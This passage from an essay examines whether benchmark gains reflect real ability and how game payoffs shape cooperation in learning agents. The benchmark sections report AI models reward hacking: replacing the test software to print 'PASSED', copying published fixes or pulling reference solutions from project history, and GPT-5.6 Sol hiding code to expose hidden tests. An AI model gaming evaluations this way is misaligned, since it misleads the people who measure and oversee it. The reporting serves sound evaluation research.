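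A model needs to learn this habit only once, so models that already have it are a better test of whether games teach anything more. The instruction-trained and reasoning models gained 2 points or less. When Liu and colleagues gave game training to the model they had already trained on mathematics, its average across all eight benchmarks rose from 46.0 to 47.9. That model had presumably already learned to reason at length and present its answers, so the games may have taught it something else. Confirming this would require giving a second copy of the model the same amount of extra training on mathematics and checking whether it gained less.

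## Do rising benchmark scores show general ability or fitting to the test?

Most of the evidence that games improve a language model's reasoning consists of benchmark scores, and researchers rely on such scores for many of their claims about AI progress. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, tests whether a model can fix bugs and add features in real software. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then examined the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. The models may have become much better at programming, come to fit this test more closely, or both.

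### Four ways to gain marks without gaining ability

A model's score can rise because its training data included the test questions. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so if someone has posted a benchmark's mathematics problems online with their answers, the model may have memorized some of them. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

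Near copies are harder to rule out. A developer who removes all 500 test problems from the training data can still train on thousands of others that differ only in their names and numbers. The model gets better at problems of that kind, but its score makes the improvement look broader than it is.

A developer can also inflate a score by releasing whichever of many versions did best, as in the earlier example of twenty versions.

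Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same sandbox, or sealed-off computing environment, in which the model had worked, so a program that replaced the Python software with a script that printed "PASSED" got full marks without fixing anything.

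### How much of a lead is ability?

Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of two numbers:

S = A + F

Suppose a model's benchmark score is the sum of ability (A), which the benchmark is supposed to measure, and fit (F), which is anything that helps on this benchmark alone. Suppose also that A and F are independent, that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across models, and that they vary equally. If one model leads another by 10 points, its expected lead in ability is 5 points, because two parts that vary equally each account for half the lead on average.

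If they vary by different amounts, the formula is

expected lead in ability = lead in score × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(F))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity differs between models. If the variance of fit is three times that of ability, only a quarter of a lead is expected to be ability.

This formula describes differences between models, so it can't explain a rise they all share. If every developer trains on the same leaked questions, all the scores may go up by 10 points while the gaps between models stay the same. The whole rise would then come from fitting to the test.

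Researchers can estimate how much of a lead comes from ability by comparing scores on different tests of the same ability. If the two models' fit to a second test is unrelated to their fit to the first, the expected lead on the second test is 5 points rather than 10. Across many models, the correlation between the two tests would be 0.5, which is also the share of a lead that comes from ability. This method works provided that ability is the only reason the tests agree.

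Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes one of the company's programming models, whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the staff suspected reward hacking. They found that the model could retrieve the reference solution from the project's stored history of changes.

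### Programming tests with the answers online

SWE-Bench Pro's predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks drawn from 12 public Python projects. Each task is based on a bug that a human programmer has already fixed. The model is given the original description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it isn't given.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this benchmark. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description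 never mentions, so a good solution that uses another name fails.

That amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the 362 tasks the engineers did not review. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Faulty tests of this kind make models look worse than they are, unless the models have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web-programming project Django, required a setting named "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django introduced such a setting around version 4.1. When a test accepts only the original programmer's choices, a model trained on the original code can score higher than one that is better at solving the problem.

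OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out anything they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model remembered, so the audit shows that contamination happened but not how many points it added.

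OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23% of the new benchmark's tasks, compared with over 70% on tests such as SWE-bench Verified. The difference doesn't show how much the models were fitted to the older tests, because the new tasks also required larger changes across several files.

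OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew its recommendation. Its engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, put the number at 200. Some of the faults can raise scores rather than lower them. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

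If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones scores 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, good guesses, memory or copying.

### Choosing the best of many

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type in a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π(i) and assumes that

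P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can ask anything they like, so developers can't simply memorise the questions. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the 17-point gap. A company that can discard the lower rating benefits from this chance variation. With margins of this size, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 20 points above its true level.

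A company has more to gain from choosing among versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that 38-point gap may be a true difference in how much visitors like their answers, but a company that could enter only one version would have had to choose without knowing which would score higher.

Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and many prompts come up again. Of those sent in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model in the same way, changing only the proportion of training examples that came from the Arena:

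| Examples from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

A language model judged the answers to the Arena prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. The MMLU result fits that conclusion, but a single other test is weak support for it. Practice at writing answers that people like would probably not teach a model more law or chemistry, but it might well have helped with letters or summaries, which the researchers did not test. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, as they acknowledge.

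*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws on their findings to argue that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, rather than how well the model performs in long, consequential work. Pleasing users is useful in a chatbot, but a high rating for it is weak evidence of general ability.

### Looking up the answer

Many models now have internet access while they work on programming tasks, and the human fixes for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are online. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

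Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports tests by Cursor, which makes programming software. When Cursor blocked these ways of finding the answer, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell sharply, while the older Opus 4.6's hardly changed. A more capable model may just be better at finding a published answer. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, so the study is hard to dismiss as advertising.

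A model that copies an answer might still have been able to work it out. Dan and colleagues found 351 tasks that a leading model had solved by copying the published fix word for word. When they blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the code, the model still solved 237 of them. Counting all 351 as successes would have overstated the model's ability, but by less than counting them all as failures would have understated it.

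METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, faced the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

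| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a figure if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest figure is far above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

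METR does not consider any of the three robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its lawyers had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating does not depend only on the model.

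### Do the gains survive a better test?

If most of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro had come from looking up answers, scores should have fallen sharply once models could no longer look them up. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. They also cut off the models' internet access, deleted the projects' histories and tested each solution in a fresh copy of the software, so that nothing else the model had tampered with could affect the result.

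The scores stayed high. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. The weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. On a set of 51 harder tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. Leading models can evidently do nearly all of these tasks without looking up the answer during the test.

Models may still have memorized some of the fixes, which have been public for a long time, because cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model saw in training. The repairs also made the benchmark easier in places, because many of them added a detail to the instructions that the tests required. One of the searches for faulty tasks started from the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the new version probably suits those models slightly better than others. Dan and colleagues guarded against repairs that gave away the answer or left the task unclear. Engineers judged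 every suspected fault, and a second engineer, who had not seen the original task, had to solve each revised task from its instructions.

Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) use public tests whose correct results a model could have memorised, so the benchmark also includes altered versions of those tests. For software that runs the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for example, the altered tests use different account balances. A working program will pass both versions, but a model that has only learned the published results will fail the altered tests.

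Benchmarks with secret questions are another check. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's set of abstract grid puzzles, the best score rose from 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in 2026. ARC Prize withholds the puzzles it uses for official scores, so leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. But developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, as they may have for ARC-AGI-3.

A new benchmark also gives developers less time to tune their models to it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, where a model works for up to several weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. About two weeks after the launch, the best model had scored 56%. It could not have reached that score through months of practice on MirrorCode itself, although it may have been trained on some of the original programs.

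### Why scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different fields. Under the simple model of ability and fit, about three-quarters of a lead on one test would carry over to another.

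Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (39 at the time of that analysis) to put models on one scale.

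Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat a model from 2019 on almost any test, even if the tests have little in common. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering only a narrow range of release dates might agree less. Its principal component analysis also filled in missing scores based on similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

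Psychologists found a similar pattern in people. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to this correlation between scores, not to how many things someone can do. A model could therefore have a wide range of skills without being generally intelligent in this sense, if each skill had developed separately.

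Researchers disagree on how many factors underlie language models' scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Ilic found a single general factor in 2023, while Burnell and colleagues found three that same year: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### General ability or training for everything?

Even a single strong factor could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, developers work on each skill separately. For example, a company might buy separate training material for mathematics, programming and office work. Its next model would improve at all three, even if nothing it learned in one field helped with the others.

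In the simple model, this would mean that fit on one benchmark is correlated with fit on the next. Scores would then be correlated for a reason other than ability, and the correlation of 0.73 would overstate how much of a lead reflects general ability.

Epoch AI finds some support for the contingent account in a second, much weaker pattern, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well on tasks that required taking actions on a computer and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, so it could be partly chance. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments is better evidence, because they would have less reason to pay for practice in every industry if practice in one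 carried over to the rest. But even if skills did carry over, a developer might still buy specialised practice to gain extra points in each field.

As evidence for the deep account, Epoch AI notes that earlier language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out that benchmarks and models influence each other. Progress appeared to speed up in 2024 on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, but the essay suggests that the two may share a measurement flaw. If similar choices shaped both measures, their agreement is weaker evidence that progress really sped up.

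Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they have not trained on, and seeing whether the general factor predicts their scores. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what the training included. Controlled comparisons such as SPIRAL's avoid this problem, but they have used small models.

People who want a model for common tasks may not care which explanation is right, since a model that has practised all of those tasks is just as useful as one with general ability. The distinction matters more for a task that no developer has prepared for. It also affects forecasts, because on the contingent account scores keep rising in every field only while companies keep paying for new training in each one.

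### Scores and real work

Software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, apply standards that automatic tests don't check. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all those in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and weren't told which changes were written by AI and which by humans.

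The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had adopted every one. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even with this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than under automatic marking. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the fault or broke something else in the software.

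This may help explain METR's earlier finding, reported in 2025, that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Newer models scored higher on the tests, and maintainers accepted more of their work. The acceptance rate seems to have risen about 10 percentage points a year less than the test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks when only the leading models are counted. Higher scores thus went with better work but exaggerated how much of it was ready to use. The models had only one attempt at each task, while human programmers usually get a reviewer's comments and a chance to revise. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the faults the maintainers found.

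## What do a game's payoffs teach about cooperation?

A benchmark scores a model on its own work, so the model has nobody to cooperate with. A multiplayer game has potential partners, but reinforcement learning usually trains each agent only to increase its own reward. Whether an agent learns to cooperate therefore depends largely on whether cooperating increases its reward, and researchers can often work that out from the payoffs before training.

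### From rivals to partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player ever benefits from cooperating, because whatever one gains, the other loses. An agent that trains only on such games may become very good at predicting its opponent, but it never gains by helping the opponent or keeping a promise.

A third player changes this. If three players compete for nine chips, two of them can cooperate to shut out the third and split the chips, though their gain comes entirely at the third player's expense.

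In a team game, whatever helps a partner also helps the agent. Changing the rewards can turn a competitive game into a team game, as the video game *Pong* shows. Each of two players moves a paddle to hit a ball, and a player who misses concedes a point. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents, each with its own neural network. The reward for conceding was always −1. The researchers varied only the reward for scoring, and rescaled the rewards to keep the training signal equally strong. When scoring earned +1, the game was zero-sum. When it earned −1, both players lost a point whenever either missed the ball, so they had the same goal.

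With the reward at +1, the agents learned to serve promptly and often bounced the ball off the walls at sharp angles. At −1, agents trained with the same method learned to cooperate. They sent the ball straight across, and at some point in every test game they settled with both paddles at the top edge of the screen, where they could keep a rally going indefinitely. They also avoided serving, which works as well as a perfect rally under this reward because a ball that nobody serves can't go out.

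Between these extremes, the agents often missed an outcome that was better for both. Suppose a player loses half a point for scoring and a whole point when the other player scores. Neither loses anything during an endless rally, so neither has a reason to end it if both can keep it up. But an agent that expects the ball to go out soon tries to score, because losing half a point is better than losing a whole one. This resembles the Stag Hunt, where a hunter settles for a hare in case the other hunter doesn't turn up to hunt the stag. Tampuu and colleagues found that rallies became much longer only when the penalty for scoring was at least three-quarters of a point. At exactly three-quarters, the agents still never found the endless rally in two of the ten test games.

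In capture the flag, two teams try to take each other's flags. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together on a version set in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each match took place on a randomly generated map, with teammates and opponents drawn from the 30. A single result after five minutes gives an agent too little information about which of its thousands of actions helped, so each agent also had its own rewards for events such as capturing a flag. The training system replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, which favoured rewards that helped a team win.

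The agents learned to defend their base, and for part of their training they followed teammates who were carrying the flag. On new maps, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. In a separate study, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games against a fixed pair of agents after 12 hours of practice. The agents reacted faster at close range and aimed better than people, but they still won more often when the researchers reduced their accuracy to about a human level.

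In the main tournament, no pair of humans beat two agents, but a human paired with an agent did so in about 5% of games. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The evidence is weak because a strong agent might win such a game without much help from its partner or much attention to what the partner was doing. The training also gave the agents no reason to help the other team or keep a truce with it.

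### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a team game, an agent never has to give up reward for its partner's sake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it does. The two traders who exchange goods by post are an example: sending the goods is cooperating and sending an empty box is defecting. Suppose these are one trader's payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trader cooperates | 3 | 0 |
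| Trader defects | 5 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates with probability q, then

expected payoff from cooperating = 3q

expected payoff from defecting = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is between 1 and 2 points, however trustworthy the partner is.

If two simple learners each start by cooperating half the time and shift towards whichever action has been earning more, both will begin to defect more, because cooperating earns each of them 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. As they do, their average payoff falls from 2.25 towards 1, but defecting still earns more than cooperating at every point.

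They would learn the opposite if they could only move together. When both cooperate with the same probability x, each earns an average of

1 + 3x − x²

This rises steadily from 1 when x is 0 to 3 when x is 1. But each learner controls only its own strategy, and it can't learn from its rewards what would happen if both changed at once.

### Cooperation through repetition

Cooperating can earn a trader more points than defecting if the two traders deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose one trader cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor γ, which is the value now of a point in the next round. If γ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the round after is worth 0.81.

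Cooperating in every round is then worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

Defecting brings 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, which is worth

5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. When γ is exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6 points. When it is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14.

Cooperation can last, but a learner may still not find it. Defecting forever is stable too, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone.

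Agents that start by playing at random also tend towards mutual defection. At first, a partner's moves don't depend on what happened earlier, so it doesn't punish defection. Defecting then earns 1 + q more per round, just as it does in a single round. An agent learns the value of cooperating only from a partner that already retaliates, and by the time either has learned to retaliate, both may have stopped cooperating.

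*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested agents that could respond to the previous round and had a discount factor of 0.96. Each agent received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and its victim −3. With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Yet over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners finished with an average of −1.98 per round, so they were defecting almost all the time.

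Agents that start with cooperative strategies don't necessarily keep cooperating. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes an experiment in which two ordinary learners started this way and cooperated at first, but later stopped.

### When fighting takes more skill than sharing

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy because each is a single move. In a richer game, one of them may require an agent to learn a complicated skill. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues designed two such games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

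In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but it can leave the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third animal. When one of them catches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are nearby.

The agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for longer. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more when the bonus for doing so was larger. To see what sort of dilemma each game contained, Leibo and colleagues played cooperative and uncooperative agents trained under different conditions against one another and put the average scores in tables like the traders'. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemmas under some conditions. Someone who saw only those tables would expect agents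 to learn much the same thing from both games.

But larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to learn to aim before it can attack. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because the wolves have to coordinate.

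These networks were tiny by current standards, most with two layers of 32 units, so we can't use the result to predict how a large model would behave. But it is a reason not to assume that a more capable learner will be either more or less cooperative.

More patient agents, meaning those that gave more weight to future rewards, defected more in both games, although patience is what makes cooperation possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues think this happened in Gathering because an attack brings a reward only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. The agents also had little means of punishing past behaviour. Foerster and colleagues note that the agents' networks were feedforward, so they kept no memory from one moment to the next and could not keep retaliating for an earlier defection.

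By contrast, agents defected less in both games when they had more experience with each other. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this experience helped them dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate the hunt in Wolfpack.

### Rewarding an agent for its partner's success

A designer who wants cooperation can change the payoffs. Suppose an agent's training reward is its own points plus w times its partner's. The traders' table becomes:

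| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trader cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Trader defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if w is more than two-thirds, and against a defector if w is more than a quarter. Once w exceeds two-thirds, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so even the simple learners that drifted into defection will learn to cooperate. If w is between a quarter and two-thirds, the agent does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, which is not what the designer wanted.

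This method requires the designer to know the partner's rewards and to measure them on the same scale as the agent's. It also works best if the partner has the same kind of reward. An agent with w set to 1 keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, because their combined score is then 5 points, compared with 2 if both defect, even though the partner gets all 5. The method therefore suits a designer who controls both agents better than one whose agent will trade with a competitor's agent.

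### Learning that anticipates a partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and changed the learning rule. An ordinary, or "naive", learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. An agent using their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), accounts for how its own strategy affects what its partner learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ by

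δ ∇₁V₁

This is a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own reward fastest, assuming its partner stays the same. LOLA adds a second term:

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the added term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's strategy would redirect its partner's learning. ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in the partner's strategy would benefit the agent, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. Their product favours changes to the agent's strategy that steer the partner in ways that help the agent. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two players could cooperate.

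Shaping doesn't produce cooperation in a single round of the traders' game. If the agent cooperates with probability p, its partner gains 1 + p by defecting, so cooperating more makes defection more attractive. In a repeated game, the agent can instead make its cooperation conditional, for example by copying its partner's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. If the partner cooperates with probability x, the agent then does too. Over a long match, the partner's average payoff is 1 + 3x − x², the same as if the two agents changed their probabilities of cooperating together. Even a naive partner now learns to cooperate, because every increase in x raises its payoff.

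LOLA agents mostly found this strategy. When they could calculate the effects of their changes exactly, they played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% by the end of training. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner, with these average rewards per round:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
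| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Each agent does better using LOLA than naive learning, whichever method its partner uses. A naive learner also does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, although the LOLA partner gets the larger payoff.

In a harder test called Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of its partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. When LOLA agents could read their partners' parameters directly, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. The proportion fell to about 60% when they had to infer a partner's strategy from its moves.

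LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner whose payoffs it knows. *COLA* (2022) points out that the partner is not naive when two LOLA agents meet. Each acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped, which *COLA* calls "arrogant". *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA considers only its immediate effect on the partner's learning, so it may miss a plan whose benefits come after many steps.

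Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) addresses this by treating the partner's entire learning process as one long game. An agent can then accept poor results in early matches if they lead the partner to learn something useful. Meulemans and colleagues developed a related method that needs no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. Their agent remembers a series of matches and can detect how the partner is changing from its behaviour.

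Such agents learn to extort naive learners. They make cooperation rewarding enough that the partner keeps learning to cooperate, but take most of the benefit themselves. When two agents that have learned to do this meet, their attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation. Training needs both naive learners, which give an agent a reason to shape others instead of simply defecting, and other shaping agents, which stop its extortion from succeeding.

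Another successor, Advantage Alignment, builds a form of reciprocity into the learning rule. For two agents, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) amounts to

A* = A₁ + βγ × H₁ × A₂

A₁ is how much better a move turns out for the agent than expected, and A₂ is the same quantity for its partner. H₁ is the sum of the agent's earlier values of A₁, with more weight on recent ones. Training favours moves that also help the partner when H₁ is positive, meaning the agent has been doing better than expected, and moves that hurt the partner when H₁ is negative. β sets the strength of this effect. To use the formula, a developer has to estimate how each move affects the partner.

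*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied a version of this method to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas consistently made models from several families greedier. With Advantage Alignment, models learned to cooperate with cooperators, punish defectors, and resist even agents trained to exploit them. However, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, excluded the original Advantage Alignment method from a tournament because it failed their check against its published results. The language-model study used an adapted version, so this failure doesn't refute its findings, but it is a reason to test them independently.

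### Training with varied partners

Ordinary reinforcement learning may be enough to teach cooperation if an agent meets varied enough partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents played half their matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. They could remember the whole match, but nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

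The learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both an ordinary learning method and a new one that predicts how a match will continue. They ended up defecting when the researchers either removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages to find out why practice against random strategies led learners to cooperate with each other, and why knowing their partner prevented it. They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to work out during a match what kind of partner it had, and to play the best response. They then froze its network and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting the way it adapted. Finally, they trained two such extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

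An agent that has to work out who its partner is will adapt to the partner's behaviour, and the partner can influence how it adapts. If the agent already knows that it faces another learner, it can learn to defect against all learners, and its partner can no longer influence it by behaving differently.

The last stage was less reliable with the ordinary learning method. Pairs of extorting agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The method assumes that a partner will adapt during the match. The learning agents had also all trained in the same mixture of partners, so the results don't show how they would treat agents from a different training run.

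Lee and colleagues trained a learning rule, rather than a strategy, with a mixture of partners. Their method, DUOS, starts each series of matches with a random strategy. After every 20-round match, a neural network uses the agent's own record of play and payoffs to update the strategy. Once trained, DUOS has no access to the partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule, though the researchers had some of this information during training. At first, copies of DUOS and naive learners each made up 40% of its training partners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers later added opponents that had learned to exploit it.

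In training matches between copies, the researchers credited both agents with the average of their two rewards, which has the same effect as setting w to 1. In matches with anyone else, DUOS was credited only with its own reward. On the traders' payoffs, two copies cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end of a series. Against a naive learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. At those rates, DUOS earns about 3.8 points more per round than its partner. The researchers then replayed each series with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had drawn it into cooperating by changing its play during the original series, not by its final strategy alone.

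DUOS also had the highest average score in the tournament's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although it lost six of its eight pairings. An agent scores more by cooperating for 3 points each than by beating a partner 2.10 to 1.30, so it can come first overall while losing most of its matches. This would be impossible if agents were rewarded only for winning.

The same rule did less well at Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight earns 4 points if the other driver swerves, but both get nothing if they crash. M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners and went straight. DUOS, which had trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma but not on Chicken, didn't swerve either, and most of those rounds ended in a crash.

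## Can agents trained by self-play cooperate with people and strangers?

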